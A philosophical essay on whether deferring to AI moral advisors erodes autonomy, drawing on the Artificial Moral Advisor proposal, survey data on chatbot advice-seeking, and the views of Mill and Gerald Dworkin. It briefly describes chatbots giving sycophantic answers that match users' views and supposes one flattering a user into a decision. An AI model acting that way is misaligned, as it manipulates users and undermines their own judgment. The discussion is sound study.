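# Deferring to AI moral advisors: autonomy, dependence and the midwife design

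## AI systems as moral advisors, and what it is to defer to one

An AI moral advisor is any AI system that people ask what they ought to do or how to judge what somebody has done. A few researchers have designed systems for this purpose, but far more often the advisor is a general chatbot such as ChatGPT, and the question is about a partner, a parent, a job or a quarrel. Advice is whatever the system offers in reply, which may include facts, considerations, options, questions in return or a verdict. A verdict is an answer about what is right or what the person should do.

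People have long taken moral advice from priests, friends and newspaper columnists, and philosophers have long disagreed about when it is sensible to act on someone else's moral judgment. Chatbots are a new setting for this disagreement because people can consult them in private, at any hour, on any subject and as often as they like.

### From the artificial moral advisor to the chatbot

*The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) proposes an AI system built specifically to give moral advice. It starts from the observation that people often fail by their own standards. Sometimes they lack information. Someone who cares about the environment may drop an empty cup in the wrong bin because they don't know what the cup is made of or where the bin's contents end up. Sometimes people have the information but judge against their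 own principles, as when a racist intuition sways a committed egalitarian. And sometimes they judge well but lack the will to act on their judgment. Advice can help with the first two problems, but it is less obvious how it can help with the third.

In the proposal, the user supplies the moral criteria. The software gathers facts, processes them in the light of those criteria and advises on "the morally best thing to do", by which Giubilini and Savulescu mean the option that best meets the criteria. For a diner who worries about farm animals, it would suggest a restaurant that serves no meat, or none from intensive farms. Most people could not state a moral theory, so the software might ask them about a series of cases, store their answers and work out rules that fit them. It might also rank several options by how closely they meet the user's criteria.

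Giubilini and Savulescu modelled their artificial moral advisor on the "ideal observer" of the philosopher Roderick Firth, who analysed moral statements in terms of how such an imaginary observer would react to them. Firth's observer knows every non-moral fact, holds all of them in mind at once, has no stake in the outcome, feels no distorting passion and never contradicts itself. No human being comes close, and they thought that software might come closer. Firth's observer is also absolute, in that its reactions do not vary with who is asking, but they dropped this feature. Their advisor's verdicts do vary, since anything of the form "you ought to do x" can be rewritten as "if *these* are your principles, then you ought to do x". Their claim that the advisor would respect its users' autonomy and even enhance it depends in large part on that conditional.

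Other designs leave the user with less or more to do. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara and Deckers (2019) call schemes "exhaustive enhancement" when designers build one conception of morality into a machine and everyone else obeys it. They reject such schemes, partly because people disagree about which ethical theory to build in and partly because a fixed system would shut out moral progress. They propose instead an assistant that questions its users.

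Engineers are now trying to build what the philosophers described. *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor*, for instance, describes a project that combines several language models and takes the Giubilini and Savulescu proposal as its starting point. Meanwhile, people already take their moral questions to the general chatbots they use for recipes and spreadsheets. These chatbots do not normally begin by collecting the user's principles. Users may mention some of what they care about, and the model fills in the rest from its training and any instructions from its developer. The answer still reads "you should", but it may depend on somebody else's principles, or on none that anyone has written down. An argument that the 2017 design respects autonomy therefore does not carry over to a chatbot without further work.

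### Who asks, and how often

About one in five British adults turns to AI for personal advice. The polling firm Opinium surveyed 2,000 British adults for the Social Market Foundation, a London think tank, which released the results on 22 October 2026. Christian Daily International's *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users* reports that 21% said they use chatbots for personal guidance, as did 42% of Generation Z adults. An undated Ipsos survey, *Nearly one in five give Britons turn to AI for personal advice*, found that 18% had used AI for advice on personal problems.

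For *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025. Of those who use chatbots at least weekly, 31% use them very often or occasionally for personal and emotional support, a category that includes help with important decisions. Only 12% do so very often. Weekly users made up roughly two thirds of the sample, so the 31% is also about a fifth of all respondents. The odds of such use fall by about a quarter with each decade of age and are about a third lower for men.

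The agreement between these surveys is reassuring, but their figure may still be too high. Enock and Margetts recruited through an online research platform, and 93% of their respondents had used a chatbot at some point, compared with 58% in a 2026 survey for the BBC that they cite. "Personal guidance" is also a broader category than moral advice. It includes rehearsing an awkward conversation as well as asking whether to have it. Enock and Margetts come closest to morality when they ask about "deep and meaningful conversations", which a quarter of weekly users have at least occasionally, but their examples include religion, politics and music as well as morality. The share of people who ask a chatbot what is morally right is therefore probably smaller than one in five, but these surveys do not measure it directly.

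People who ask AI for personal advice tend to be pleased with it. In the Social Market Foundation poll, 54% of them found it more helpful than family and friends, and another 30% found the two equally helpful. These figures come from about 420 people who had kept asking, so they probably underrepresent those who tried it once and found it useless. The population as a whole is less positive. Among Enock and Margetts' respondents, 38% trust chatbots at least somewhat about personal relationships, while 90% trust friends and family. Still, in a UK survey of 750 people that the Bennett School (2025) at Cambridge described, about one in five had at least once taken a chatbot's relationship or dating advice over that of a therapist or trusted friend.

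The best evidence on people seeking explicitly moral advice from AI comes from American research on religion. DeSteno (2026), in *People of faith are finding a new moral guide in AI*, a column for the *Washington Post*, wrote that "millions are seeking moral guidance from AI chatbots" and that believers do so more than others. The column draws on two preregistered studies led by the psychologists Helen Zheng and Liane Young, with DeSteno as a co-author. Zheng, Law and colleagues (2026), in *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, asked 695 US adults how often they seek moral advice from an AI chatbot, on a scale from "never" to "once a day or more". People who prayed and attended services more often also asked chatbots more often, with correlations of 0.31 in one study and 0.33 in the other. The link is modest, accounting for about a tenth of the variation between people.

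Most of the link between religious practice and asking chatbots for moral advice seems to reflect a general habit of asking. Zheng and colleagues also measured how often each person sought moral advice from 13 other sources, none of them religious or AI. Once they adjusted for this, the link shrank by 81% in the first study, to a level that chance could explain, and by 66% in the second. DeSteno's column says the pattern held after such an adjustment, but for the link itself that is true only of the second study. A smaller, indirect link survived in both studies. Religious respondents were somewhat more likely to regard chatbots as trusted moral authorities, and people who regarded them that way asked more. General respect for authority, which the second study measured separately, did not improve the prediction.

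Zheng and colleagues conclude that AI supplements the other advisors in a religious person's life rather than replacing them. They add that they make no claim about whether people who ask for moral advice then follow it. The British polls don't settle that question either. Even a person who preferred a chatbot to a trusted friend may have done so because the chatbot gave better reasons.

### Information, reasons, deference and dependence

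Maya has a job offer abroad, and her father has early-stage dementia. She describes the situation to a chatbot and asks, "Should I go?"

Her case is harder than the one with the cup, where the principle was settled and only the facts were missing. Maya may already know most of the facts, but she does not know how much she owes her father and how much of her own life she may keep for herself. Giubilini and Savulescu's software could prompt her to say how she has weighed such things before and apply her answers. But if she has never settled the matter, the software has no principle of hers to apply, and any system that gives her a verdict has to supply one itself.

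She could do several quite different things with the reply, and people tend to call all of them "relying on AI".

Maya might take only information from the chatbot. It explains how early dementia tends to progress, what home care costs and what to ask the new employer about leave. She takes most of this on trust, as everyone does with facts they cannot check. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, give the example of Rahij telling Sonja that it is raining, which she believes without looking. Maya is in much the same position, and she still has to judge for herself what to do with the facts. But a reply that dwelt on the misery of caring for a parent and left out the rest could steer her without ever saying what she should do.

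Or she may be persuaded by reasons. Suppose the chatbot points out that her father can still take part in this decision now, and may not be able to in two years. Maya had not thought of that, but she sees that it matters and decides to talk to him before she answers the employer. The chatbot has changed her mind, but her conclusion rests on a reason she understands for herself. Landes and colleagues call this learning by "inspiration", and compare it to Rahij pointing at the window so that Sonja sees the rain. The source need not be reliable. In another of their examples, Rahij makes a running joke that Sonja has messed up the statistics in her new paper, which prompts her to think back and find a real mistake. Likewise, Maya need not care whether the chatbot understands anything about fathers, but she does need to check that the reason is a good one, since people can be persuaded by bad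 ones.

Deferring to an advisor means adopting its verdict because the advisor gave it, not because one sees the reasons for it. Maya defers if a chatbot tells her she should take a job and she accepts this because the chatbot recommended it. Even if the reply includes reasons, they may not have persuaded her, since she may have skimmed them or taken them as a sign that the chatbot is knowledgeable. One way to tell the difference is to imagine she learns the next morning that the reply was meant for another user. If the reasons had persuaded her, she can still check whether they hold in her own case, but if she had deferred, she has lost the only support for her belief. According to Landes and colleagues, what we learn by deference depends on the speaker's authority, and doubts about the speaker spread to everything we learned from them.

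Deference can also be partial. Maya might work through the money, the flights and her father's wishes on her own, and defer to the chatbot on only one claim, such as that grown children do not owe their parents a career. If the rest of her reasoning depends on that claim, she has deferred on the most important part.

Maya has not necessarily made a mistake. Researchers who study how people use AI more often speak of "overreliance", which *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) defines as relying on a model beyond its warranted capabilities, by accepting wrong outputs or delegating what one should not. That definition works well for a diagnosis or a piece of code, which somebody can check. As the paper points out, it is much harder to apply to life choices and ethical judgments, which have no clear benchmark for a correct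 answer. Whether Maya deferred depends on how she came to her view, so it can be answered even if nobody can say whether she ought to go. Deferring is not quite the same as trusting, either. Trust is an attitude, while reliance is something people do, sometimes to save time or effort. Maya could doubt the chatbot and still let it decide, because she is tired and the employer wants to know by Friday.

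Dependence takes longer to appear. Suppose Maya takes the job. A month later she asks the chatbot whether to tell her new manager about her father, then whether it was wrong to miss a Sunday call, then whether she owes an aunt an apology. After a year she no longer decides such things without it, or no longer feels able to. Ibrahim and colleagues make a similar distinction between overreliance, a failure of judgment on a particular occasion, and "overdependence", a pattern of substituting the system's processes for one's own judgment. They note that each can arise without the other. Maya could defer once, about the job, and never ask again. She could also become dependent while rarely deferring, if she weighed every reply carefully but could not bring herself to decide until she had one. This second possibility matters for any advisor that withholds verdicts, since people might come to depend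 on its questions too.

Substitution happens when the advisor's judgment takes the place of one that the user would otherwise have formed. Information and reasons can influence a user's judgment without replacing it. Deference replaces it for the decision at hand, and dependence on verdicts makes this a habit. If Maya defers to a chatbot but would otherwise have done whatever her aunt said, the chatbot has replaced the aunt's judgment, not Maya's. The finding that people add AI to their other advisors instead of replacing them is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, because a person can keep all her old advisors and still stop making up her own mind.

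Maya may lose something of value by letting the chatbot decide, and it may matter whether she does so once or for years. That depends on what it means to govern one's own life and on what actually happens to people who hand over such decisions. If there is a loss, the remedy might be a "midwife" advisor, designed to question, inform and challenge users so that they reach their own judgment. The questions are therefore whether deferring to AI moral advisors reduces people's autonomy, and whether a midwife design would prevent this.

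## What Mill and Dworkin mean by autonomy, and what each predicts

Autonomy means governing one's own life. Philosophers disagree about what that requires, and two of their accounts give Maya different reasons to worry about her chatbot. John Stuart Mill, the English philosopher who published *On Liberty* in 1859, thought that people learn to judge well by judging. If he is right, a habit of taking the chatbot's verdicts should harm Maya's judgment even if every verdict is right and she is glad to have it. The American philosopher Gerald Dworkin developed his account from the 1970s onwards and set it out in *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988). He thought that people can live under somebody else's direction and still be autonomous, provided they can reflect on the arrangement and nobody has tampered with their reflection.

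Both concerns appear in current work on AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) divides autonomy into authenticity, which is roughly whether people's beliefs and values are their own, and agency, their ability to make choices and act on them. Both depend on competence, which includes understanding, planning and self-regulation. Mill's worry is mainly about competence and Dworkin's mainly about authenticity. The report adds that researchers have no agreed definition of autonomy in people's dealings with AI, which makes the effects hard to measure. Researchers could find that users still endorse their own values, and conclude that their autonomy is intact, without testing the competence that Mill worried about.

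### Judgment as a power that grows by use

Mill's word for autonomy was "individuality", and his main target was custom, the habit of living as one's neighbours live. In chapter 3 of *On Liberty*, he concedes that it would be absurd to live as if nobody had learned anything before. Customs are evidence of what experience has taught other people, and so they have a claim to a person's "deference". But those people's experience may have been too narrow, or they may have misread it. A sound custom may also fail to suit somebody whose character or circumstances are unusual. And even a sound and suitable custom does nothing to develop a person who follows it merely because it is the custom.

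That last complaint applies best to an AI moral advisor. The complaints about narrow experience and poor fit are weaker against a chatbot that has learned from far more people than Maya's neighbours have and has heard a good deal about her father. But better verdicts do not answer the complaint that following them leaves her own judgment idle. Mill's reason is that "the mental and moral, like the muscular powers, are improved only by being used." He argues that people exercise perception, judgment and "even moral preference" only when they make a choice, and that someone who acts merely because others do makes no choice. He says the same of believing a thing only because others believe it, which is close to deference.

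Mill lists what people need to choose a plan of life for themselves. They need observation, reasoning and judgment to foresee what will happen, energy to collect what the decision requires, discrimination to decide, and firmness and self-control to stick to the decision. A verdict would relieve Maya of only some of this work. She still has to observe her father closely enough to describe him, and she will need firmness to get on the plane or turn the job down. The chatbot does the foreseeing and the discriminating, so if Mill is right, those abilities should suffer first. He also thinks that people exercise such qualities "exactly in proportion" to the share of their conduct that they settle by their own judgment. One verdict about a job should therefore weaken Maya's abilities very little, but a year of verdicts about managers, missed calls and aunts should weaken them a good deal more.

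Mill makes two claims without separating them. The first is that people who defer get no practice, so their judgment does not improve. The second is that adopting an opinion is likely to weaken people's reason if they do not find the grounds for it convincing. If only the first is true, Maya's judgment falls behind that of an imaginary twin who decides for herself. If the second is true as well, her judgment also becomes worse than it was a year ago. A researcher who tested chatbot users before and after a year of use, without a comparison group, could miss the first kind of loss.

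Mill supports all this with an analogy and no data. He also makes a judgment about what is valuable, which data could not confirm or refute. He allows that someone might be guided along a good path without using any of these faculties, but asks what that person's "comparative worth as a human being" would be. If machines in human form could build the houses, try the legal cases and even say the prayers, he thinks it would still be a considerable loss to exchange human beings for them. A reader can share this view even if a year of verdicts does not weaken Maya's judgment, and a reader who rejects it may still be alarmed if her judgment gets worse.

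### Whether every choice trains judgment

A muscle grows under load whether or not the lifting achieves anything, but judgment probably needs more than repeated use. Somebody who settles every dilemma by tossing a coin or following the first impulse makes plenty of choices and learns little from them. Mill's list suggests that he would agree. Observing, foreseeing and discriminating train the chooser, and people can choose without doing much of any of these.

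They can also do all of this work after hearing someone else's verdict. Maya could ask what the chatbot has overlooked, or whether it would say the same if her brother had received the offer. She might end up agreeing with it after working about as hard as if she had never asked. So how often she adopts a verdict without doing the work matters more than how many verdicts she receives. The two will tend to go together, since people often ask for a verdict to avoid the work, but a study that counted only conversations could not separate them.

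A harder problem for Mill is that people often get poor feedback on their moral choices. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had long disagreed about how far to trust expert intuition. In 2009 they agreed that experience makes it reliable only where situations follow regular patterns and people can learn those patterns through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. If Maya goes abroad and her father declines, she won't find out how he would have fared had she stayed, and nothing that happens later will show her how much she owed him. If making such choices teaches people little, they don't lose much by giving up the practice.

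I would not expect this to be equally true of every part of moral judgment.

Maya finds out within minutes whether she has misread her father's mood, or whether a friend took a blunt remark as an insult. She can also compare her judgments with each other, and her aunt can tell her when she is being unfair. Practice should therefore improve people's ability to notice what matters and predict how others will react more than their ability to weigh one duty against another. An advisor might also give Maya feedback she would not otherwise get, for instance by pointing out that she has forgiven herself for the same thing she still holds against her brother.

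### Why Mill welcomes advice

Mill's view still allows for advisors. In chapter 4, he writes that people owe each other help in telling the better from the worse, and he thinks politeness makes them too slow to point out one another's faults. Others may offer a person considerations and exhortations, and even press these on him, "but he himself is the final judge".

Mill opposes compulsion because he thinks people have a greater interest in their own well-being than almost anybody else has, and that even the most ordinary person knows their own feelings and circumstances far better than an outsider can. Outsiders rely on general presumptions, which may be wrong or, even when right, misapplied. Mill concludes that letting others constrain people for their own good is a much greater evil than the errors people make by ignoring advice.

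A chatbot compels nobody, so it does not violate the principle Mill defends in this chapter. But his reasons still bear on how far to trust its verdicts. It has only Maya's side of the story, told on a bad evening, and has to fill the gaps with general presumptions about fathers and daughters. That is a good reason for her to make the final judgment herself, but she could easily just approve whatever the chatbot recommends. Nobody would have wronged her if she did, and Mill allows others to stop people from giving up their freedom only in extreme cases, such as selling themselves into slavery. But by the argument of chapter 3, she would be harming herself.

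Mill's defence of liberty covers conduct that affects only the person concerned, and Maya's choice plainly affects her father. Mill says others may condemn someone who breaks "a distinct and assignable obligation" to another person, so if Maya has such an obligation, she cannot tell her aunt that the matter is nobody else's business. But his argument about practice applies to moral questions even where his argument for leaving people alone does not, because he counts moral judgment among the powers that grow only by use. He does think that people develop their concern for others when they are held to strict rules of justice, so a chatbot that firmly told Maya to ring her father every Sunday might train her to care about him. Yet she could acquire the habit of ringing without developing the moral judgment to tell when a call is not enough.

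### Growing alike

Mill also feared that people were becoming more alike. He complained that the English now read the same things, went to the same places and directed their hopes and fears to the same objects. He blamed education, commerce, better communications and above all public opinion. He thought this sameness harmed individuals, because a coat fits only if it is made to measure or chosen from a whole warehouse, and a life is no easier to fit. He thought it also harmed society, because people learn which ways of living work by watching others try them, in what he called "experiments of living".

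People can change and still be alike in Mill's sense. He writes that custom permits change "provided all change together", as when fashions in dress change once or twice a year and everybody follows them. An AI moral advisor with many millions of users could have this effect, since a developer who updates the model may change the advice they all receive in the same week. Anyone testing Mill's prediction should therefore check whether users' moral views move together after an update, as well as whether the range of views narrows.

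The prediction that people will become more alike is less secure than the one about skill, because it holds only if the advisor gives different people similar verdicts. Giubilini and Savulescu's design would not, since its verdicts depend on each user's own criteria. Language models' answers also tend to match the views of whoever is asking (sycophancy). If a model's answers supported both sides of a family quarrel, the family would remain as divided as before, or become more so. Convergence would not always be a loss, either. Mill valued diversity of opinion only "until mankind are much more capable than at present" of seeing all sides of the truth, and a user who drops a cruel opinion after talking to a chatbot has improved by becoming more like other people.

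### Gerald Dworkin on reflection

Gerald Dworkin started from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's idea that people have desires about their own desires. Maya wants the job, but she suspects that part of its appeal is getting away from her father's illness, and she would rather not be moved by that. Wanting the job is a first-order desire, and wanting not to be moved by the wish to escape is a second-order one.

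In early papers such as *The Concept of Autonomy* (1981), Dworkin held that people are autonomous only when they identify with the influences that motivate them and that identification meets procedural constraints. Vice's thesis *Personal Autonomy* (1999) sets out the two resulting conditions. Authenticity requires that people identify with their desires, goals and values. Procedural independence requires that no influence, such as manipulation, deception or brainwashing, has made that identification alien to them.

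Procedural independence rules out influences that subvert people's ability to reflect and permits those that improve it. It cannot require freedom from all influence, because everyone gets a language and their first convictions from other people. Vice reports that Dworkin admitted the difficulty is telling the two kinds of influence apart without making up the answer case by case. A chatbot helps Maya reflect if it points out that her father can still take part in the decision, and gets in the way if it uses flattery to persuade her that any decision she makes will be the loving one. A warm but one-sided reply at two in the morning is harder to classify. Intention may not matter, since a reply can disable reflection without anyone having planned it.

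By 1988 Dworkin had changed the first condition. He now described autonomy as "a second-order capacity to reflect critically upon one's first-order preferences and desires", along with the ability to accept or change them in the light of higher-order ones. On this version people need only be able to ask whether they approve of their motives, and don't have to approve of them all. One of his reasons was that the old condition misdescribed brainwashing, which wrongs people by damaging their ability to approve or disapprove, whatever they end up approving of. Another was that people waver. Maya may accept her wish to escape on Monday and disown it on Wednesday, and it would be odd to say that she became less autonomous in between.

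Dworkin therefore applied the idea to whole lives, or long stretches of them, and judged single acts by whether the person acted voluntarily. Other philosophers also use the word for particular areas of a life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) gives the example of addicted smokers, who may govern their lives in general but be helpless about cigarettes. Both uses are helpful for thinking about AI advice. If Maya defers once about the job, we learn very little about whether she runs her own life, but the question becomes serious if she defers about everything for years. She might also control her career but be unable to settle anything about her family without asking the AI.

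Vice objects that an unused capacity is not worth much. A person could have every mental resource Dworkin asks for, never use any of them, and still count as autonomous. Vice prefers to treat autonomy as something people achieve. They need not deliberate endlessly to achieve it, since they can settle their attitude to a kind of motive once and then act on it for years. Suppose Maya could question her reliance on the chatbot at any time but never does. She is still autonomous by Dworkin's 1988 definition, but on Vice's view that is doubtful.

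### Principles that one did not write

Dworkin thought autonomous people must be independent in how they come to choose, but not in what they choose. An autonomous person may be "a tyrant or a slave, a saint or sinner" (quoted in Vice), and may live as God, a priest or the community directs. He argued that if autonomy excluded these lives, it would also exclude loyalty, commitment and love, because they too involve letting other people's needs and wishes decide what one does. If autonomy required independence in what one chooses, Maya would lose some of hers merely by keeping a promise to her father. And if a person can autonomously live as a priest directs, it is hard to see why they could not also autonomously follow a chatbot's directions.

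Dworkin defended a similar position about morality. *Moral autonomy* (1988), a chapter of his book, examines the view that a moral agent must be autonomous, which he finds in philosophers as different as Kant, Nietzsche and Sartre. It opens with Kant's idea that the will can regard itself as the author of the law it is subject to, and Hegel's remark that striving for a morality of one's own is futile. Dworkin thought that philosophers had confused several claims, some trivially true and others "profoundly false". He counted the claim that people must author their own moral principles among the false ones. He argued that people no more invent their morality than they invent the language they speak. They learn it from parents, schools and traditions, and can make its principles their own by examining them and taking responsibility for acting on them.

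Maya learned at home that children should look after their parents, and that principle can still be hers. If a chatbot suggests to her that the duty has limits, that principle can become hers in the same way. But a verdict about this job and this father applies a principle, and letting someone else apply a principle is different from learning one. So Dworkin removes one objection to deference, but he does not show that taking a moral verdict on trust is a good way to form a moral view.

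Vice also notes that Dworkin expected people who reflect critically on their values in daily life to tend to distrust uncritical acceptance of authority, tradition and custom. Dworkin meant this as a plausible guess about psychology, not as part of his definition of autonomy. It implies that people who are highly autonomous in his sense will defer less to chatbots than others do, even though they remain free to defer. If a study found that heavy users were less reflective, researchers would then have to work out whether the heavy use or the lack of reflection came first.

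### Regress, adaptation and other people

Critics of this account ask what makes Maya's second-order desires her own. Suppose she approves of her habit of consulting the chatbot. If first-order desires need second-order approval, that approval seems to need approval too, and so on without end. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) distinguishes two kinds of reply. Structural accounts, such as Frankfurt's, concern how a person's attitudes fit together. Frankfurt answered that the series can stop at a desire the person holds wholeheartedly. Procedural accounts, such as Dworkin's, concern how the person came to have the attitude. The paper argues that both face problems over how people attribute autonomy to one another.

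The procedural reply seems more useful for AI advice. Suppose Maya worries about her habit, asks the chatbot whether she relies on it too much, and accepts its answer that she does not. Her approval may be wholehearted, but she based it on an answer from the advisor she was trying to assess. To notice this problem, we have to ask how she reached her view, and not just whether she holds it wholeheartedly. Researchers who want to know whether users endorse their reliance should therefore ask them away from the advisor, after telling them accurately how it works.

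People also adapt their preferences to what they can get. The philosopher Jon Elster compared this to the fox in the fable, who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. After a year of verdicts, Maya may find deciding alone so uncomfortable that she comes to prefer not to, and she would sincerely say so on any questionnaire. Dworkin can reply that a preference formed without her awareness fails the test of procedural independence. People also shape their preferences openly, as when someone learns to enjoy a quieter life after an injury, and that may be autonomous. To tell the two apart, one can ask whether Maya would keep her preference if she understood how it arose and could realistically do otherwise. The second condition is demanding because, if she has lost the ability to decide alone, she cannot realistically do so even when told that she is free to.

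Vice makes a related objection using Stevens, the butler who narrates Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day*. Stevens has thought a great deal about what makes a butler great, and he identifies with that ideal and lives by it. He leaves the larger moral questions to his employer, Lord Darlington, whose judgment he trusts. Darlington turns out to be working for better relations with Nazi Germany. Vice argues that Stevens meets both of Dworkin's conditions but still does not govern his own life, because his reflection never goes deep enough. She would require "radical" reflection and the competence to act on its results.

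A defender of Dworkin could say that Stevens lacked the capacity after all if he was unable to ask whether Darlington deserved his service, and that if he was able to ask but did not, he still governed his own life, though badly. Some philosophers would reject the second claim. Knutzen (2020), in *The Trouble with Formal Views of Autonomy*, contrasts formal accounts like Dworkin's with accounts that require an ability to recognise and respond to the norms that apply to one's choices. *Autonomy and Orthonomy* defends the second kind of account, arguing that self-governance always depends on a capacity for good governance. On such a view, Maya's autonomy depends partly on whether she can still see what she owes her father, which makes the view similar to Mill's concern with judgment.

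If autonomy has requirements of this kind, somebody has to decide what counts as good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a demanding version, which denies autonomy to people who freely choose to live under others' command, and warns that only approved ways of life may then count as autonomous. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people have judged members of oppressed groups non-autonomous for failing to meet such criteria. A nun or an army recruit could reasonably object to being called non-autonomous, and so could a user who had thought carefully about her limited time and chosen to leave her minor dilemmas to a machine.

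Feminist philosophers in particular have objected that theories of autonomy describe a person who reflects alone. Relational accounts hold that people develop and keep the ability to govern themselves through their relationships with others. Catriona Mackenzie set out an influential version in "Three Dimensions of Autonomy" (in Veltman and Piper, eds., 2014). She distinguishes self-determination, the freedom and opportunity to make important choices, from self-governance, the skills to make choices that express who one is. The third dimension is self-authorisation, which means regarding oneself as entitled to decide and answerable for the decision. People find it hard to sustain that attitude if those around them treat their judgment as worthless.

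Dworkin can accept most of this. He never supposed that people acquire the capacity for reflection without help from others, and he can treat bad relationships as one of the things that damage it. Self-authorisation is harder for him to accommodate. Maya might reflect clearly on her motives, free of manipulation, and still feel that she is not the sort of person who can be trusted with a decision. A study that tested only her reasoning would miss this form of dependence. An advisor could increase or reduce her trust in herself. Bengio and colleagues observe that supportive relationships can strengthen autonomy by building people's confidence, but they describe the case of AI companions, chatbots designed to engage users emotionally, as more ambiguous. If Mackenzie is right, researchers should ask users how far they trust their own judgment as well as testing how good it is.

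### Ronald Dworkin on endorsement

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, a different person, also wrote about autonomy but asked a different question. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, he considered what rights people with dementia have, and held that someone remains the same person through even the most serious dementia. His work on equality and the good life is more relevant to moral advice. There he argued that nothing makes people's lives better for them unless they endorse it. On this view, a man who dislikes religion does not live a better life because the state makes him pray, however valuable prayer may be. Dworkin also thought that living well means responding skilfully to a challenge, which nobody can do on another person's behalf.

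Suppose staying with her father is the better life for Maya, but she stays only because the chatbot told her to. Ronald Dworkin's argument implies that staying does not improve her own life until she sees some value in it, though it may do her father a great deal of good. She could come to see that value later, once she is there, so his argument does not imply that taking a verdict is wrong in itself. Gerald Dworkin's account does not address whether staying improves her life, because it explains what it is to govern a life and leaves open what makes a life go well.

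Others think that control has value in its own right. The philosopher David Enoch holds that autonomy itself makes a life better, other things being equal, and that people's lives are more autonomous the more control they have over them. If so, Maya may lose something by deferring even if her judgment stays sharp and she approves of the arrangement. Experiments could show how much control people give up, but they could not detect this loss.

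### What each view predicts

Mill's view predicts that people who regularly adopt an advisor's verdicts without working through them will judge worse on their own than similar people who decide for themselves. This should happen even if the verdicts are right, and the gap should grow with the share of decisions people hand over. Their judgments should also become more alike over time if the advisor gives similar verdicts to different people.

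Mill's prediction that people who take a chatbot's verdicts will come to judge worse is hard to test where people disagree about the right answer. A partial solution is to test how people judge. Researchers could give them a new case without the chatbot and record which considerations they notice, whether they treat like cases alike, and whether they change their view when a relevant fact changes. Mill's prediction fails if, after a long enough period, regular users do as well on such tests as comparable people who never took verdicts. Regular users might even do better, which would be stronger evidence against the prediction. Apprentices learn partly by copying, and someone who has read several hundred sensible verdicts may have learned how to reach one.

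Gerald Dworkin's view predicts that deference does no harm to users who know that they are deferring, would endorse it on reflection and were not manipulated into it, and that it does harm when any of these conditions is missing. Dworkin did not make this prediction himself. He defines autonomy, and under his definition approval gained through manipulation does not count as autonomous, whatever happens afterwards. Testing the prediction requires the further assumption that a loss of autonomy shows up in people's lives, for example as regret, a feeling that the decision was never theirs, or an inability to reconsider it.

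With that addition, a researcher could give two groups the same verdicts and the same honest account of how the advisor works, but use flattery to get only one group to accept the verdicts. The researcher would then reveal the flattery and ask everyone whether they stood by their decisions. Dworkin's view implies that the flattered group would disown more of their decisions. Mill's view gives no reason to expect a difference, as long as both groups did equally little thinking.

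Mill and Dworkin disagree most clearly about a person who defers often, knows it, has thought about it and is content. Dworkin's account implies that this person is fine, while Mill's implies that their faculties will slowly decline. But Dworkin defines autonomy as a capacity to reflect, and if that capacity fades without use, even willing and well-informed deference could eventually damage autonomy as he defines it. A finding that such people lose the ability to question their own motives would count against the prediction drawn from his account, though not against his definition. If they lost only some skill at weighing duties, Mill would be right that moral skills need practice, and Dworkin could still say that they govern their own lives.

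Mill's and Dworkin's answers can differ, as Maya's year abroad shows. Suppose that she took the job on the chatbot's advice and has since asked it about her manager, the missed call and her aunt. Now her aunt proposes that her father move in with her, and the chatbot is unavailable. Mill predicts that Maya will overlook things she would once have seen, such as how her father feels about leaving his house, even if every earlier verdict was sound. To apply Dworkin's view, one would show her the record of her conversations and ask whether she had realised how often she simply did what the chatbot said, and whether she would choose to carry on. If she would, and nobody has flattered or misled her, and she could still realistically decide for herself, his view implies that the year has done her no harm. If the record dismays her, his view implies that the year has harmed her.

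## Taking moral judgments on trust

People learn most of what they know from others. Maya believes that her father has dementia because a doctor told her, and she could not have interpreted the tests herself. Nobody thinks less of her for that. If she may take the diagnosis on trust, it is not obvious why she shouldn't do the same with a verdict about the job.

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, explained why such trust is normally rational. People have good reason to believe something if they have good reason to think somebody else has good reasons for it. Maya has good reason to think the doctor has evidence about the dementia, because the doctor trained for years and carried out the tests. Hardwig thinks this is enough, even if Maya could never understand the tests. People who insisted on checking everything would run out of time and end up with cruder beliefs than people who trusted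 the right experts. Experts rely on each other too. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number.

He concludes that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. Laypeople may raise objections, but they have to let the expert judge whether the objections are any good. They can reasonably refuse to defer if they have grounds to think the expert is biased, lying or covering for colleagues. If the best experts disagree, laypeople should suspend judgment or, if they can't, admit that they are choosing on some basis other than reason.

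Hardwig limited this argument to claims for which there is evidence. In an earlier article, he had discussed moral reasoning as a dialogue between presumed equals, and equals have no general reason to defer to each other. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* uses a similar idea to answer a puzzle that the philosopher Sarah McGrath raised. Luc, who regards Sarah as an expert on geography, asks her where Tartu is and believes her when she says it is in Estonia. If there are moral facts too, some people should know more of them than others, and believing those people should be just as natural. But it seems odd to believe that eating meat is wrong merely because a knowledgeable friend says so. The paper suggests that people are suspicious of deferring to someone who is no better placed to judge than they are. If that is the whole explanation, deferring should no longer seem odd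 when an advisor does know better.

### Google Morals

Many people let Google Maps direct them around a city without embarrassment. In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Howell (2012) imagines a similar app, Google Morals, that answers moral questions. He thinks there would be something wrong with people who simply believed its answers, even if they knew it was reliable. Even so, he thinks people who cannot easily find the right answer themselves should often ask the app, though it would have been better if they had found the answer without deferring.

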